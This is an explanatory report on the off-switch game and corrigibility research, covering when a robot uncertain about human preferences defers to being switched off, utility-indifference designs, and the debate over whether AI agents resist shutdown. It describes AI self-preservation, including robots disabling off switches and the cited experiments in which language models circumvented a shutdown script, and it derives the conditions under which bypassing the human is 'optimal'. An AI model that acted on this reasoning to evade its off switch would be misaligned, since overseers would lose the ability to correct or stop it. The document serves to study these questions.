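# Learning from being switched off: the off-switch game and human intervention as information about reward

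## Why a machine might learn from being stopped

When a person stops a machine, the stop may be evidence of what they want. Suppose a robot arm is clearing a kitchen table. It has carried off two plates and is closing its gripper on a wine glass when the woman beside it hits the stop button. What should the machine conclude from this?

An ordinary controller learns nothing from being stopped, and when the power returns, the arm reaches for the glass again. But people seldom press stop buttons for no reason, and she let both plates go by. She may still be drinking from the glass, the arm may have been moving too fast for anything breakable, or the phone may have rung. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, take a bold reading in which a robot that someone turns off in a panic should infer that whatever it was about to do has a very low reward, and avoid it later.

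Much of the formal work on humans stopping machines builds on the off-switch game, a model introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; usually cited by its 2017 conference date). In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a human allow or stop it. The central result is that a robot unsure of what the human wants does better by letting the human control the switch, provided the human is not too error-prone. The model distinguishes a human pressing the switch from a lightning strike that also turns the robot off, because only the press depends on what the robot was about to do.

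### Rewards, policies and beliefs

A reward function assigns a number to what the robot does, higher when the result suits the person better. The woman's might give 1 point for a cleared glass and subtract 3 for a broken one. Jeon and colleagues define it over trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, such as reaching for a glass, gripping it, lifting it and carrying it to the sink. Economists use "utility" for nearly the same thing, a number for how desirable an outcome is. In the off-switch game, utility is how much one proposed action is worth to the human. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The arm has a policy, and so does the woman, whose policy determines when she presses the button.

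The robot cannot look up her reward function, so it starts with a prior belief, a set of probabilities over the reward functions she might have. When she presses the off switch, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update this prior to a posterior belief, shifting probability toward the reward functions that made a press likely and away from those that made it unlikely.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the reverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards. The usual evidence is a demonstration, such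 as a person clearing a table while a robot records it. Stopping the robot gives it much less information, because the person chooses between only two options, pressing the button or letting the robot continue.

### Allowing for mistakes

"Optimal" is a strong word for someone lunging at a button. If she never erred, one press would prove that stopping was better than carrying on. The standard way to weaken this is the noisily rational human (also "Boltzmann-rational"), a model of a person who chooses better options more often and makes costly mistakes more rarely than cheap ones. Suppose letting the arm continue is worth U to her, and stopping it is worth 0. Then

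P(she lets it continue) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βU))

where β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 she flips a coin. As β grows, her choice follows the sign of U more and more reliably.

A made-up example shows how β affects the inference. The robot assigns an 80% probability to her wanting the glass cleared, in which case carrying on is worth +1, and a 20% probability to her wanting it left alone, in which case it is worth −3. Then she presses the button.

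| β | Chance of a press if she wants it cleared | Chance of a press if she wants it left | Posterior that she wants it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 95% | 47% |
| 3 | 5% | over 99% | 84% |

At β = 1, she wrongly stops the mildly useful action about a quarter of the time but wrongly allows the harmful one only one time in twenty. The press is physically the same in every row, so the robot can't infer β from it, even though how far the press moves the robot's belief depends on β.

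Jeon and colleagues derive this formula as the least committal distribution (technically, the maximum-entropy one) for a person whose choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available. A wider margin means a lower β. This is a respectable justification, but it doesn't show that people follow the formula when they use stop buttons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the formula as a very simple kind of suboptimality.

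Papers define β in opposite ways. The 2017 paper divides U by β, so β = 0 stands for a perfectly rational human and β = ∞ for a random one. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the now more common convention, in which β = 0 stands for random behaviour. This report follows the second convention from here on, so a higher β means fewer mistakes.

### Why a machine might avoid the switch

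All of this assumes that the button works when she presses it. A machine that can plan around the button is another matter.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made the classic argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which held that advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves "unless explicitly counteracted". The accompanying conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot designed to choose whichever action best serves its goal of playing good chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so preventing the switching-off scores higher than permitting it, and the robot chooses to prevent it. This reasoning doesn't depend on a fear of death, and it applies to almost any goal that takes time to achieve.

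Russell's version, in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 essay in Scientific American, features a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) attributes this problem to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down a fixed, known objective and the machine optimises it. Suppose the arm at the table has "clear everything" as its only objective. Her press then gives it no information about whether clearing the glass is a good idea, and is just an obstacle to clearing the table.

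Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument draws a conclusion about a whole agent from what serves a single goal. An agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for human preferences. Staying switched on can serve one goal and damage another, so we can't infer what the agent will do without knowing its goals and how they weigh against each other. Thorstad mainly targets a stronger claim, that agents would resist shutdown even if their continued operation led to existential catastrophe. That claim needs still more premises, since a catastrophe would also damage many of the goals an agent might have.

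*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Gallow's argument that randomly selected desires only bias an agent toward choices such as self-preservation and don't guarantee them. It replies that if a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, it follows logically that an early shutdown lowers attainment of that goal. The reply seems right about one such goal taken alone, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's point, because the agent may have other goals.

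Experiments don't settle the dispute either. Thorstad discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models worked on mathematics problems and learned partway that the next request would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply reduced this to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad thinks this modestly supports the claim that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but gives very little support to claims about catastrophe, since nothing harmful was at stake in the task. Results for newer models vary widely with the set-up. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found non-compliance with stop requests between 0.8% and 3.6% across three settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, let agents make decisions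 about their own future and recorded self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes.

Thorstad also objects that the standard arguments describe an agent weighing up shutdown before anyone has asked for it. A human's request gives the agent new evidence, because it is a credible sign that carrying on risks a bad outcome. An agent that cares about such outcomes should then think worse of carrying on, and may come to prefer shutting down. Thorstad grants that defenders of the original argument could answer by assuming agents that are badly confused about human preferences or indifferent to them, but insists that they would have to argue for this.

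The shutdown-avoidance argument is strongest as a conditional claim. A machine has a reason to stop a human from pressing its off switch if its objective is fixed, that objective gives no weight to what the human wants, and a press provides no information about the objective. There is more than one condition that engineers can try to change.

### Making the machine indifferent

One early attempt kept the fixed objective and adjusted the payoffs around the switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) built on the idea of utility indifference, from Armstrong's 2010 paper of the same name. In its model, the agent acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain errors, and a second, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The obvious design applies U_N if the button isn't pressed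 and U_S if it is.

The obvious design fails in both directions. If shutting down pays too little, the agent will accept some cost to keep the button from being pressed. If it pays too much, the agent will accept a cost to bring the press about, and a robot arm that can't reach its own button might do so by swinging at the glassware until somebody panics. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's first action, a₁:

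f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is therefore E[U_N | no press; a₁] whether or not the button is pressed. The agent shuts down when the button is pressed, and it will not give up any U_N to make a press more or less likely.

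The agent also won't give up anything to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey a stop command takes even a moment of useful time, the agent leaves the command out, because the correction term compensates it for any loss if it is shut down.

A second, odder flaw is that the agent can have a reason to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent values each plan by what happens when the button isn't pressed. Under this plan, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values the plan at 10 and builds the arm. The paper calls this managing the news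 and leaves the shutdown problem open.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this approach can at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, so it has no positive reason to keep the switch working. The machine also doesn't learn from being stopped, because the compensation is designed so that a press makes no difference to the agent, and the press leaves U_N unchanged. The arm at the table would halt, receive the compensation, and go on valuing a cleared glass as before.

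Soares and colleagues considered an agent uncertain about its own utility function, the approach the off-switch game later adopted, but were not convinced by it. Their example is an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction while remaining unsure what produces it. Such an agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. It could learn what satisfies people, but not that satisfaction was the wrong target. The off-switch game avoids this problem by making the agent uncertain about the human's own preference and treating her pressing the switch as evidence of it. But that only helps if the designers have correctly described how her preference relates to her pressing the switch, so the objection still applies as a concern about misspecification, a mismatch between the machine's model of the human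 or her goals and the truth.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of off switches often conflate three questions. One is whether a machine would accept being stopped if it could bypass the switch. This question is about incentives, and the off-switch game was designed to answer it.

A machine can let itself be switched off every time the button is pressed and learn nothing from it, as the indifferent agent does. Some designers want roughly this property, called safe interruptibility, in which interruptions do not change the policy an agent ends up learning. A machine might also learn a lot from her first press, become confident that it knows what she wants, and disable the button before she can press it again.

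A theorem about rational humans cannot establish whether the stops people actually make are good training data. An intervention is any human act that stops, overrides or takes over from a machine while it is working. The person intervening has a limited view and takes time to react. She may press the stop button two seconds late, so that the robot links the stop to the wrong movement. She may press it because the arm startled her, or let a clumsy grasp continue because the button is across the kitchen, and the robot would then treat her inaction as approval.

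## The off-switch game of 2017

The off-switch game has one human, one robot and one round. The robot has one candidate action, and the only uncertainty is how much that action is worth to the human. The game leaves out cases where the human presses the button late, presses it because they are startled, or is far from it.

In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell said the inspiration for the paper came partly from the corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues. It also came from Russell's conversations with other AI researchers, who kept bringing up the option of simply turning a system off. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors thought these researchers were missing a fairly simple point about incentives, and they wanted a model that showed it clearly.

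### Players, moves and payoffs

The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it. Disabling the off switch and then carrying on is one way to do this.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can defer, which means telling the human what it proposes to do and waiting for her decision. She then either lets the action go ahead, and the robot carries it out as promised, or she switches the robot off.

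Let U be the action's value to her, measured so that having the robot off is worth 0. The table shows what she receives in each case.

| Robot's move | She chooses to allow | She chooses to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Each cell holds one number because both players have the same payoff. The robot's objective is the human's utility, and it gains nothing separately from staying on. The players differ only in that the human knows U and the robot doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this in standard form by adding a player called Nature, which draws U from a probability distribution. The human sees the draw, while the robot has only beliefs about it.

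Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human can't write down her utility function correctly, so the robot starts out unsure. But a robot could know her tastes exactly and still misjudge U, because she may know something about the world that it doesn't. For example, it might know that she hates noise but not that builders have moved in next door to the hotel it is about to book.

In the game, the robot chooses whether the human can switch it off. Filan asked in the interview why the human doesn't just press the button. Hadfield-Menell answered that the model is meant to measure a robot's incentive to bypass oversight, so bypassing has to be one of the robot's options.

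Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in a footnote to *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that letting the robot turn itself off closes a loophole. If only the human could turn it off, a designer could get a robot that never touches its switch by making "being off" its goal. That robot would look perfectly cooperative but do nothing useful. When it can also turn itself off, it does so immediately, which reveals the trick.

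### Measuring the incentive to defer

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her. If the robot defers, it gets U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise. Its incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's belief about U. The first part is the expected value of deferring. The robot then subtracts the best it could do without her, which is E[U] if it acts and 0 if it switches itself off. When Δ is positive, deferring is the robot's best move. When Δ is negative, the robot does better by cutting her out.

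It helps to compare deferring with each alternative separately:

- Compared with acting at once, deferring gains E[−U·(1 − π(U))]. The two moves have different results only when she stops the robot, and in those cases she spares herself U (which is a gain if U is negative).
- Compared with switching off, deferring gains E[π(U)·U], because the two moves have different results only when she lets the action through.

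Δ is the smaller of these two gains. *The Off Switch*, an early talk on the same model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, called them the incentives for corrigibility and for functionality. A robot without the first incentive disables its switch, and a robot without the second turns itself off and never does any work.

### A human who never errs

In this game, a rational human allows the action if U is 0 or more and stops it if U is below 0. So π(U) is always 1 or 0, and a robot that defers gets max(U, 0), which is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise.

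That is enough to prove the main theorem. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so Δ is never negative. A robot facing a rational human never loses anything by leaving the switch in her hands.

With a rational human, the gain from deferring rather than acting at once is Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], the harm she prevents, averaged over the robot's belief. The gain from deferring rather than switching off is Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], the benefit she lets through, averaged the same way. Both gains are positive, and so Δ is strictly positive, exactly when the robot gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad.

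Russell gives a numerical example in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Neth (2025) retells the example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with a human named Alice and her AI assistant, Rob. Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely.

- If Rob books without asking, the expected value is the midpoint of the range, which is 10.
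- If Rob does nothing, the value is 0.
- If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that the hotel is worth more than 0 and Alice approves. In those cases it is worth 30 on average. In the other 40% she refuses and gets 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

So Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. This is also the expected loss she prevents. The hotel would have been bad for her 40% of the time, with an average loss of 20 in those cases, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

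The proof holds even when Rob has little doubt. Neth moves the range to between −10 and 90, so that Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the incentive has shrunk from 8 to 0.5. For a uniform belief running from −a to b, with b larger than a, the incentive is a²/(2(a + b)). It falls quickly as a shrinks, because a bad outcome becomes both less likely and less severe.

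A bell-shaped belief behaves similarly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ for a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive grows with σ and shrinks as μ moves away from zero in either direction. It shrinks on the negative side too because a robot that expects the action to be bad can switch itself off instead.

The theorem gives Rob a positive incentive to let Alice switch it off only if its belief about her utility straddles zero. Short accounts of the result often leave out this condition and say that uncertainty makes a machine willing to be switched off. If Rob is unsure whether the hotel is worth 5 or 50 to Alice, it is very uncertain about her utility, but she would approve the booking either way. Δ is then 0, and Rob has no reason to prefer asking to booking. Russell's own summary, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, accurately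 calls the incentive "non-negative".

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reproduces the result in a different set-up, in which the human sends a signal about her preferences and the robot uses it to estimate her utilities. It proves that the robot won't disable its switch if the human is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities.

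### A switch that trips at random

The theorem depends on the human's choice tracking U. Suppose we replace Alice with a loose wire that cancels 40% of bookings, whatever the hotel is like, and Rob has his original belief, from −40 to 60. If Rob leaves the wire in place, the booking goes through 60% of the time and is worth 10 on average when it does, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Booking at once is worth 10, so Δ is −4 and Rob should bypass the wire.

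Alice also cancels 40% of bookings, but the ones she cancels are at bad hotels, so leaving the decision to her is worth 18.

In general, if the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p that is independent of U, then deferring is worth p·E[U]. This lies between 0 and E[U], and the robot can get the larger of those two by acting or by switching itself off. So Δ is never above zero. It equals zero only if E[U] is 0 or if the switch is certain to produce the outcome the robot would have chosen.

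Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this argument in the early talk to explain why ordinary reward design fails. Suppose a designer gives the agent one fixed reward for doing its task and another for being shut down, and the agent treats shutdown as an event with a set probability. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is a weighted average of the two. It can do better by securing the higher reward, either by disabling the switch or by shutting itself down immediately. They concluded that for almost any choice of rewards, the agent will be "either useless or dangerous". The exception is when the two rewards exactly balance, which is the indifference that Soares and colleagues had arrived at.

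Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connect this to a habit in AI research. In a standard planning problem, a machine that is unsure about its reward function can replace all the possibilities with their average and behave in exactly the same way, so researchers seldom represent the uncertainty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* points out that this shortcut is valid only if no further evidence about the objective can arrive. If Rob replaces "anywhere from −40 to 60" with "10", booking at once still looks worth 10. But asking also looks worth 10, since a rational Alice would approve any hotel worth 10, so Rob's incentive of 8 to ask disappears even though nothing about Alice or the hotels has changed.

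### A robot that is certain

The paper gives a separate result for that last case, in which the robot is certain of one value of U. The result follows directly from the definition of Δ, because there is only one possible value, so no averaging is needed.

- If the robot is sure that U is some number above 0, its best alternative is to act at once, which is worth U. So Δ = π(U)·U − U = −U·(1 − π(U)).
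- If the robot is sure that U is some number below 0, its best alternative is to switch itself off, which is worth 0. So Δ = U·π(U).

Under either expression, Δ is zero if the human is sure to make the right call, allowing the good action or stopping the bad one, and negative if there is any chance of a mistake. The paper states as a corollary that if the robot is certain, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational. Even then, deferring only ties with the best alternative, so a certain robot has no reason to keep its switch working.

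(Readers who check this against the 2017 paper will find that the printed equation has its two cases exchanged. It gives −U·(1 − π) for negative U and U·π for positive U. Taken literally, those expressions are never negative, so a certain robot would always be content to defer, which contradicts the corollary. Hadfield-Menell prints the cases the right way round in the thesis.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't find the corollary surprising. If the robot knows U, it knows everything relevant that the human knows, so her involvement can only add errors.

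But the corollary applies to any robot that is certain, even if it is wrong. Suppose Rob is sure that the hotel is worth 10, and expects Alice to approve a hotel worth 10 nine times out of ten. Rob calculates that asking her lowers the expected value by 10 × 0.1 = 1, so it books without asking. If the hotel is actually worth −40 to her, Rob can't find that out before booking. Even if Alice pressed the switch first, Rob would stay certain and treat the press as one of her occasional mistakes, because it gives every other value zero probability and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

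A machine with no uncertainty will also accept shutdown if its designer rewards it for being off. The off-switch game concerns one particular incentive to accept shutdown, which comes from treating the human's choice as better informed than the robot's own guess.

### A human who sometimes errs

Real people make mistakes, and the paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think no responsible designer would put an off switch within the toddler's reach. The car has very little uncertainty about its task, which is to drive safely to the preschool. Something could still be wrong with its driving, but a toddler would have trouble understanding the problem, let alone responding well to it. Their argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning, so they say it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

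To turn this into mathematics, the paper assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The theorem is then

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(correction)

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, or how fast the chance that she allows the action rises as the action gets better. A correction is any case in which she overrules what the robot would have done alone. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so she corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so she corrects it by letting the action go ahead.

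The derivation is short. Let f be the normal density. Its slope at u is −(u − μ)·f(u)/σ², which we can rearrange as

(u − μ)·f(u) = −σ²·f′(u)

Multiply both sides by π(u) and add up over all values of u. The left side becomes E[π(U)·(U − μ)]. Integration by parts moves the slope on the right side from f to π and flips the sign, which leaves σ²·E[π′(U)]. (The boundary terms vanish because f goes to zero at both ends.) So

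E[π(U)·U] = μ·E[π(U)] + σ²·E[π′(U)]

This is the value of deferring. To get Δ, subtract max(μ, 0), the value of the best alternative. If μ is positive, the μ terms combine to −μ·(1 − E[π(U)]), which is −μ times the chance that she presses. If μ is negative, there is nothing to subtract, and μ·E[π(U)] is −|μ| times the chance that she lets the action through. Both match the formula. (The paper's proof sketch assigns these two cases the wrong way round as well, but its final formula is right.)

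The term |μ|·Pr(correction) is the expected loss from being overruled at random. If her choices had nothing to do with U, as with the loose wire, each correction would lose |μ| on average. This term is large for the toddler because the car's estimate strongly favours carrying on over stopping in the road, which makes |μ| large, and small children press buttons often, which makes Pr(correction) high.

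The term σ²·E[π′(U)] is the gain from her judgement. It is large when the robot is very unsure (high σ²) and her choice responds strongly to how good the action is (steep π). With the toddler, both factors are close to zero because the car has little uncertainty and the toddler is about as likely to press the switch on a safe drive as on a dangerous one.

For a noisily rational human, π(U) is the formula given earlier, 1/(1 + e^(−βU)), and so

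E[π′(U)] = β·E[π(U)·(1 − π(U))]

The quantity π(1 − π) is largest when she is equally likely to press or not, and near zero when her decision is almost certain. So the robot has little reason to consult a person who almost always presses, or one whose choices are only weakly related to U.

The table below shows how the two terms trade off. In the first two rows, the robot's belief is a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as Rob's original belief about the hotel. In the last two, the mean is the same but the spread is much narrower. A human with β = 0.05 is quite unreliable. She approves a hotel worth 10 only 62% of the time, though she stops one worth −40 about 88% of the time.

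| Robot's belief about U | Human | Gain from her judgement | Cost of random overruling | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 10, standard deviation 28.87 | Never errs | 10.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 28.87 | β = 0.05 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 3 | Never errs | 0.0046 | 0.0043 | 0.0003 |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 3 | β = 0.05 | 0.1 | 3.8 | −3.7 |

The unsure robot should defer even to the unreliable human. The confident robot gains almost nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses a good deal by deferring to an unreliable one, as in the toddler example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said in their early talk that the robot's uncertainty "needs to grow" with the human's suboptimality for the robot to remain correctable.

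Two special cases follow from the formula. If μ is 0, the expected loss from overruling is zero, and deferring is optimal when the human is noisily rational and does better than chance. If E[π′(U)] is negative, so that on average she is more likely to stop an action the better it is, Δ is negative for any μ and σ. Deferring in this game means carrying out her decision, so the robot can't interpret her answer and do the opposite, even where that might serve it better. This is one reason the paper's comparison with gathering information is imperfect.

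Under the noisily rational model, the human makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, which is a rather favourable assumption. The early talk also considered someone who applies a cut-off consistently but sets it in the wrong place because she misjudges her own preferences. Suppose Alice is too thrifty and refuses every hotel worth less than 20 to her. With Rob's uniform belief from −40 to 60, she now approves 40% of the time and gets 40 on average when she does, so asking is worth 16. That is less than the 18 it would be worth if she judged correctly, but still well above the 10 from acting without asking. For a cut-off of t, the value of asking is 18 − t²/200, and Rob does better by asking unless she is off by 40 or more in either direction. So a consistent bias need not remove the robot's incentive to ask, if the robot is unsure enough.

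The formula takes the car's belief as given and can't check it, which is easy to miss in the toddler example because the car seems so clearly right to keep control. If the brakes are failing and the car doesn't know, it computes a small σ and a large μ and ignores the passenger, whoever the passenger is. Filan expressed unease about this kind of "calculated deference" in the interview. A robot that weighs each stop command before obeying could be wrong about what the person wants, or about how her actions relate to it, and some mistakes can't be undone. He would have preferred a robot that complies even when it thinks the order is a bad idea.

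Hadfield-Menell replied that calculated deference necessarily does better within the model, because it is the optimal policy there and plain obedience usually isn't. He thought that whether to build it depends on how well the designers have identified the features that matter for the decision. In his view, they have done this roughly well enough for self-driving cars, but where designers are much less sure, the machine should simply defer, at least for a long initial period. This seems like a large concession, because it means a designer can't use the theorem to decide whether to rely on it.

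### The designer's trade-off

Uncertainty can make a robot defer, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine whether it should be made as uncertain as possible. They add a designer, who programs the robot before knowing which customer will get it. The designer knows how U varies across the customer base, for example from market research. The robot will receive a noisy indication of what its customer wants. The designer can keep the robot artificially unsure by telling it that this indication is noisier than it really is.

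In the paper's simulations, this does raise Δ, but it lowers customers' average utility once the robot is more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Average utility peaks when the spread of the robot's belief equals the spread that correctly applying Bayes' rule would give.

In the basic game, the robot has only one action to propose and the human never errs, so deferring is already the best move and more doubt changes nothing. Extra doubt leads to worse results when the human makes mistakes, because the robot then hands her decisions that it would have got right. It also hurts when the robot must choose which action to propose, since she can veto a bad proposal but can't replace it with a better one.

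A hypothetical case shows the second problem. Suppose one hotel in a town is worth 60 to Alice and each of the others is worth −40. A robot that has learned her preferences proposes the right one, and she gets 60. A robot that knows nothing about her preferences proposes a hotel at random, and she refuses unless it is the right one. Her average gain is then 30 if the town has two hotels and 6 if it has ten. The uninformed robot never harms her and always respects her veto, but with ten hotels it is of little use to her.

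In the simulations too, when the robot has more actions to choose from, securing a given level of Δ causes a larger reduction in the value it can produce. "The Off-Switch Game" infers that maintaining an incentive for human oversight will probably get harder as AI systems' decisions become more complex. It advises designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

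Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that the inference methods of the time couldn't track uncertainty about objectives well enough for systems advanced enough to pose a threat. He saw such models mainly as tools for analysis, and didn't think that designing a present-day system as the solution to one would by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk.

### What the game assumes

The theorems are proved, so any doubt about them must concern their premises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the game as an abstraction, comparable to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and acknowledge much of what it omits.

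- The game lasts one round. The robot can't ask again, and nothing that it learns from a press carries over to a later decision. The authors leave sequences of decisions to future work.
- Feedback is free. Neither the robot's question nor the human's answer costs anything. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that some cost is unavoidable, because people have to spend time and mental effort working out what they want. Even a small cost can matter: in the version where Rob is 90% sure, the gain from asking is only 0.5, so any question that costs Alice more than that isn't worth asking.
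- The human knows what the action is worth. She needn't be able to explain or write down her preferences, but she has to recognise whether this action is better than having the robot off. She also has to understand correctly what the robot is proposing. The paper mentions uncertainty about the robot's plans as a complication that it leaves out.
- The human's decision is the only source of information about U. The authors call this an important limitation. If the robot could learn about her preferences in some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.
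- Asking doesn't change what she wants. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might alter Alice's preferences, and that Rob could even have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy.
- The robot's picture of the human is accurate. Its belief about U matches the distribution from which U really comes, and it knows π, including how error-prone she is. The authors name misspecification as a subject for later work.
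- The robot maximises her expected utility. The game starts from a machine that already has this objective and doesn't explain how to build one. Neth grants the assumption for the sake of argument, while observing that nothing in the transformer architecture, the basis of current language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule.
- Disabling the switch costs the robot nothing, and there is only one human. The paper lists both as simplifications. A cost for disabling the switch would strengthen the incentive to defer, so this simplification, unlike free feedback, counts against the result that the authors wanted.

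## Theory: human mistakes and wrong models of the human

A noisily rational human makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, which strengthens the case for deferring to her. To see how much, suppose instead that Alice gives the wrong answer with some fixed probability ε, whether the hotel is mildly disappointing or a disaster. Perhaps she taps the wrong button, or the line is bad and Rob hears "yes" as "no".

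### How many mistakes the robot can afford

Every wrong answer costs Alice |U|, the size of U without its sign. If she refuses a hotel worth 30, she misses out on 30, and if she approves one worth −30, she loses 30. So deferring to her is worth what a perfect human would get, minus the average cost of her mistakes:

E[max(U, 0)] − ε·E|U|

Let G be E[max(U, 0)], the good that the action might do, and let L be E[max(−U, 0)], the harm that it might do, both averaged over the whole of Rob's belief. Then E[U] = G − L and E|U| = G + L. Without Alice, Rob can get G − L by booking or 0 by doing nothing. Subtracting the larger of these from G leaves the smaller of G and L, so

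Δ = min(G, L) − ε·(G + L)

and deferring pays as long as

ε ≤ min(G, L) / (G + L)

In the original hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8, so Alice can be wrong up to 8/26 of the time, or about 31%. When Rob's belief runs from −10 to 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, and the limit falls to 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Neth gets the same figure by working through the probability of each answer. For a uniform belief from −a to b, with b at least as large as a, the limit is a²/(a² + b²).

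| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Chance that the hotel is good for Alice | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 50% | 50% |
| −40 to 60 | 60% | 31% |
| −25 to 75 | 75% | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | 1.2% |
| −3 to 97 | 97% | 0.1% |

A robot with no idea whether the hotel is good should consult anyone who is right more than half the time, but one that is 97% sure should consult only someone who is wrong less than about once in a thousand answers. Neth concludes more generally that, for any error rate above zero, a confident enough robot will do better by not asking.

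These limits are strict because they assume that the human errs as often on large stakes as on small ones. Suppose instead that Alice judges perfectly except when a hotel's value is within 9 of zero, where she flips a coin. With Rob's belief running from −10 to 90, she is wrong 9% of the time, about seven times the limit in the table. But she errs only when little is at stake, so her mistakes reduce the payoff by 0.405 on average. That is less than the 0.5 that Rob would gain by asking a perfect human, so Rob should still ask. A designer therefore can't predict from the error rate alone whether a robot will defer.

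### Any belief and any pattern of mistakes

The same derivation works if the chance of a mistake varies with U. Write e(U) for that chance, and the incentive becomes

Δ = min(G, L) − E[|U|·e(U)]

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* uses a different method to obtain a general result. Standard game theory assumes rational players, so the paper represents a human who errs as a rational human who sometimes has the wrong utility function. She sometimes maximises her real utility and otherwise maximises its exact opposite. Since she has only two buttons, choosing the worse one is the same as maximising the opposite utility.

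The robot's choice then depends on five numbers. Let p be the chance that the action is good, g its average value when it is good, and h the average harm when it is bad. Let r₊ be the chance that she allows a good action, and r₋ the chance that she stops a bad one. Then:

- Deferring is worth p·r₊·g − (1 − p)·(1 − r₋)·h.
- Acting at once is worth p·g − (1 − p)·h.
- Deferring beats acting if (1 − p)·r₋·h > p·(1 − r₊)·g, which means that the harm she prevents exceeds the good she blocks.
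- Deferring beats switching off if p·r₊·g > (1 − p)·(1 − r₋)·h, which means that the good she lets through exceeds the harm she lets through.

(The printed versions differ. The paper's main theorem has r₋ where its own proof has 1 − r₋, and the corollary that compares acting with deferring leaves out a term, so that its condition for acting could never hold.)

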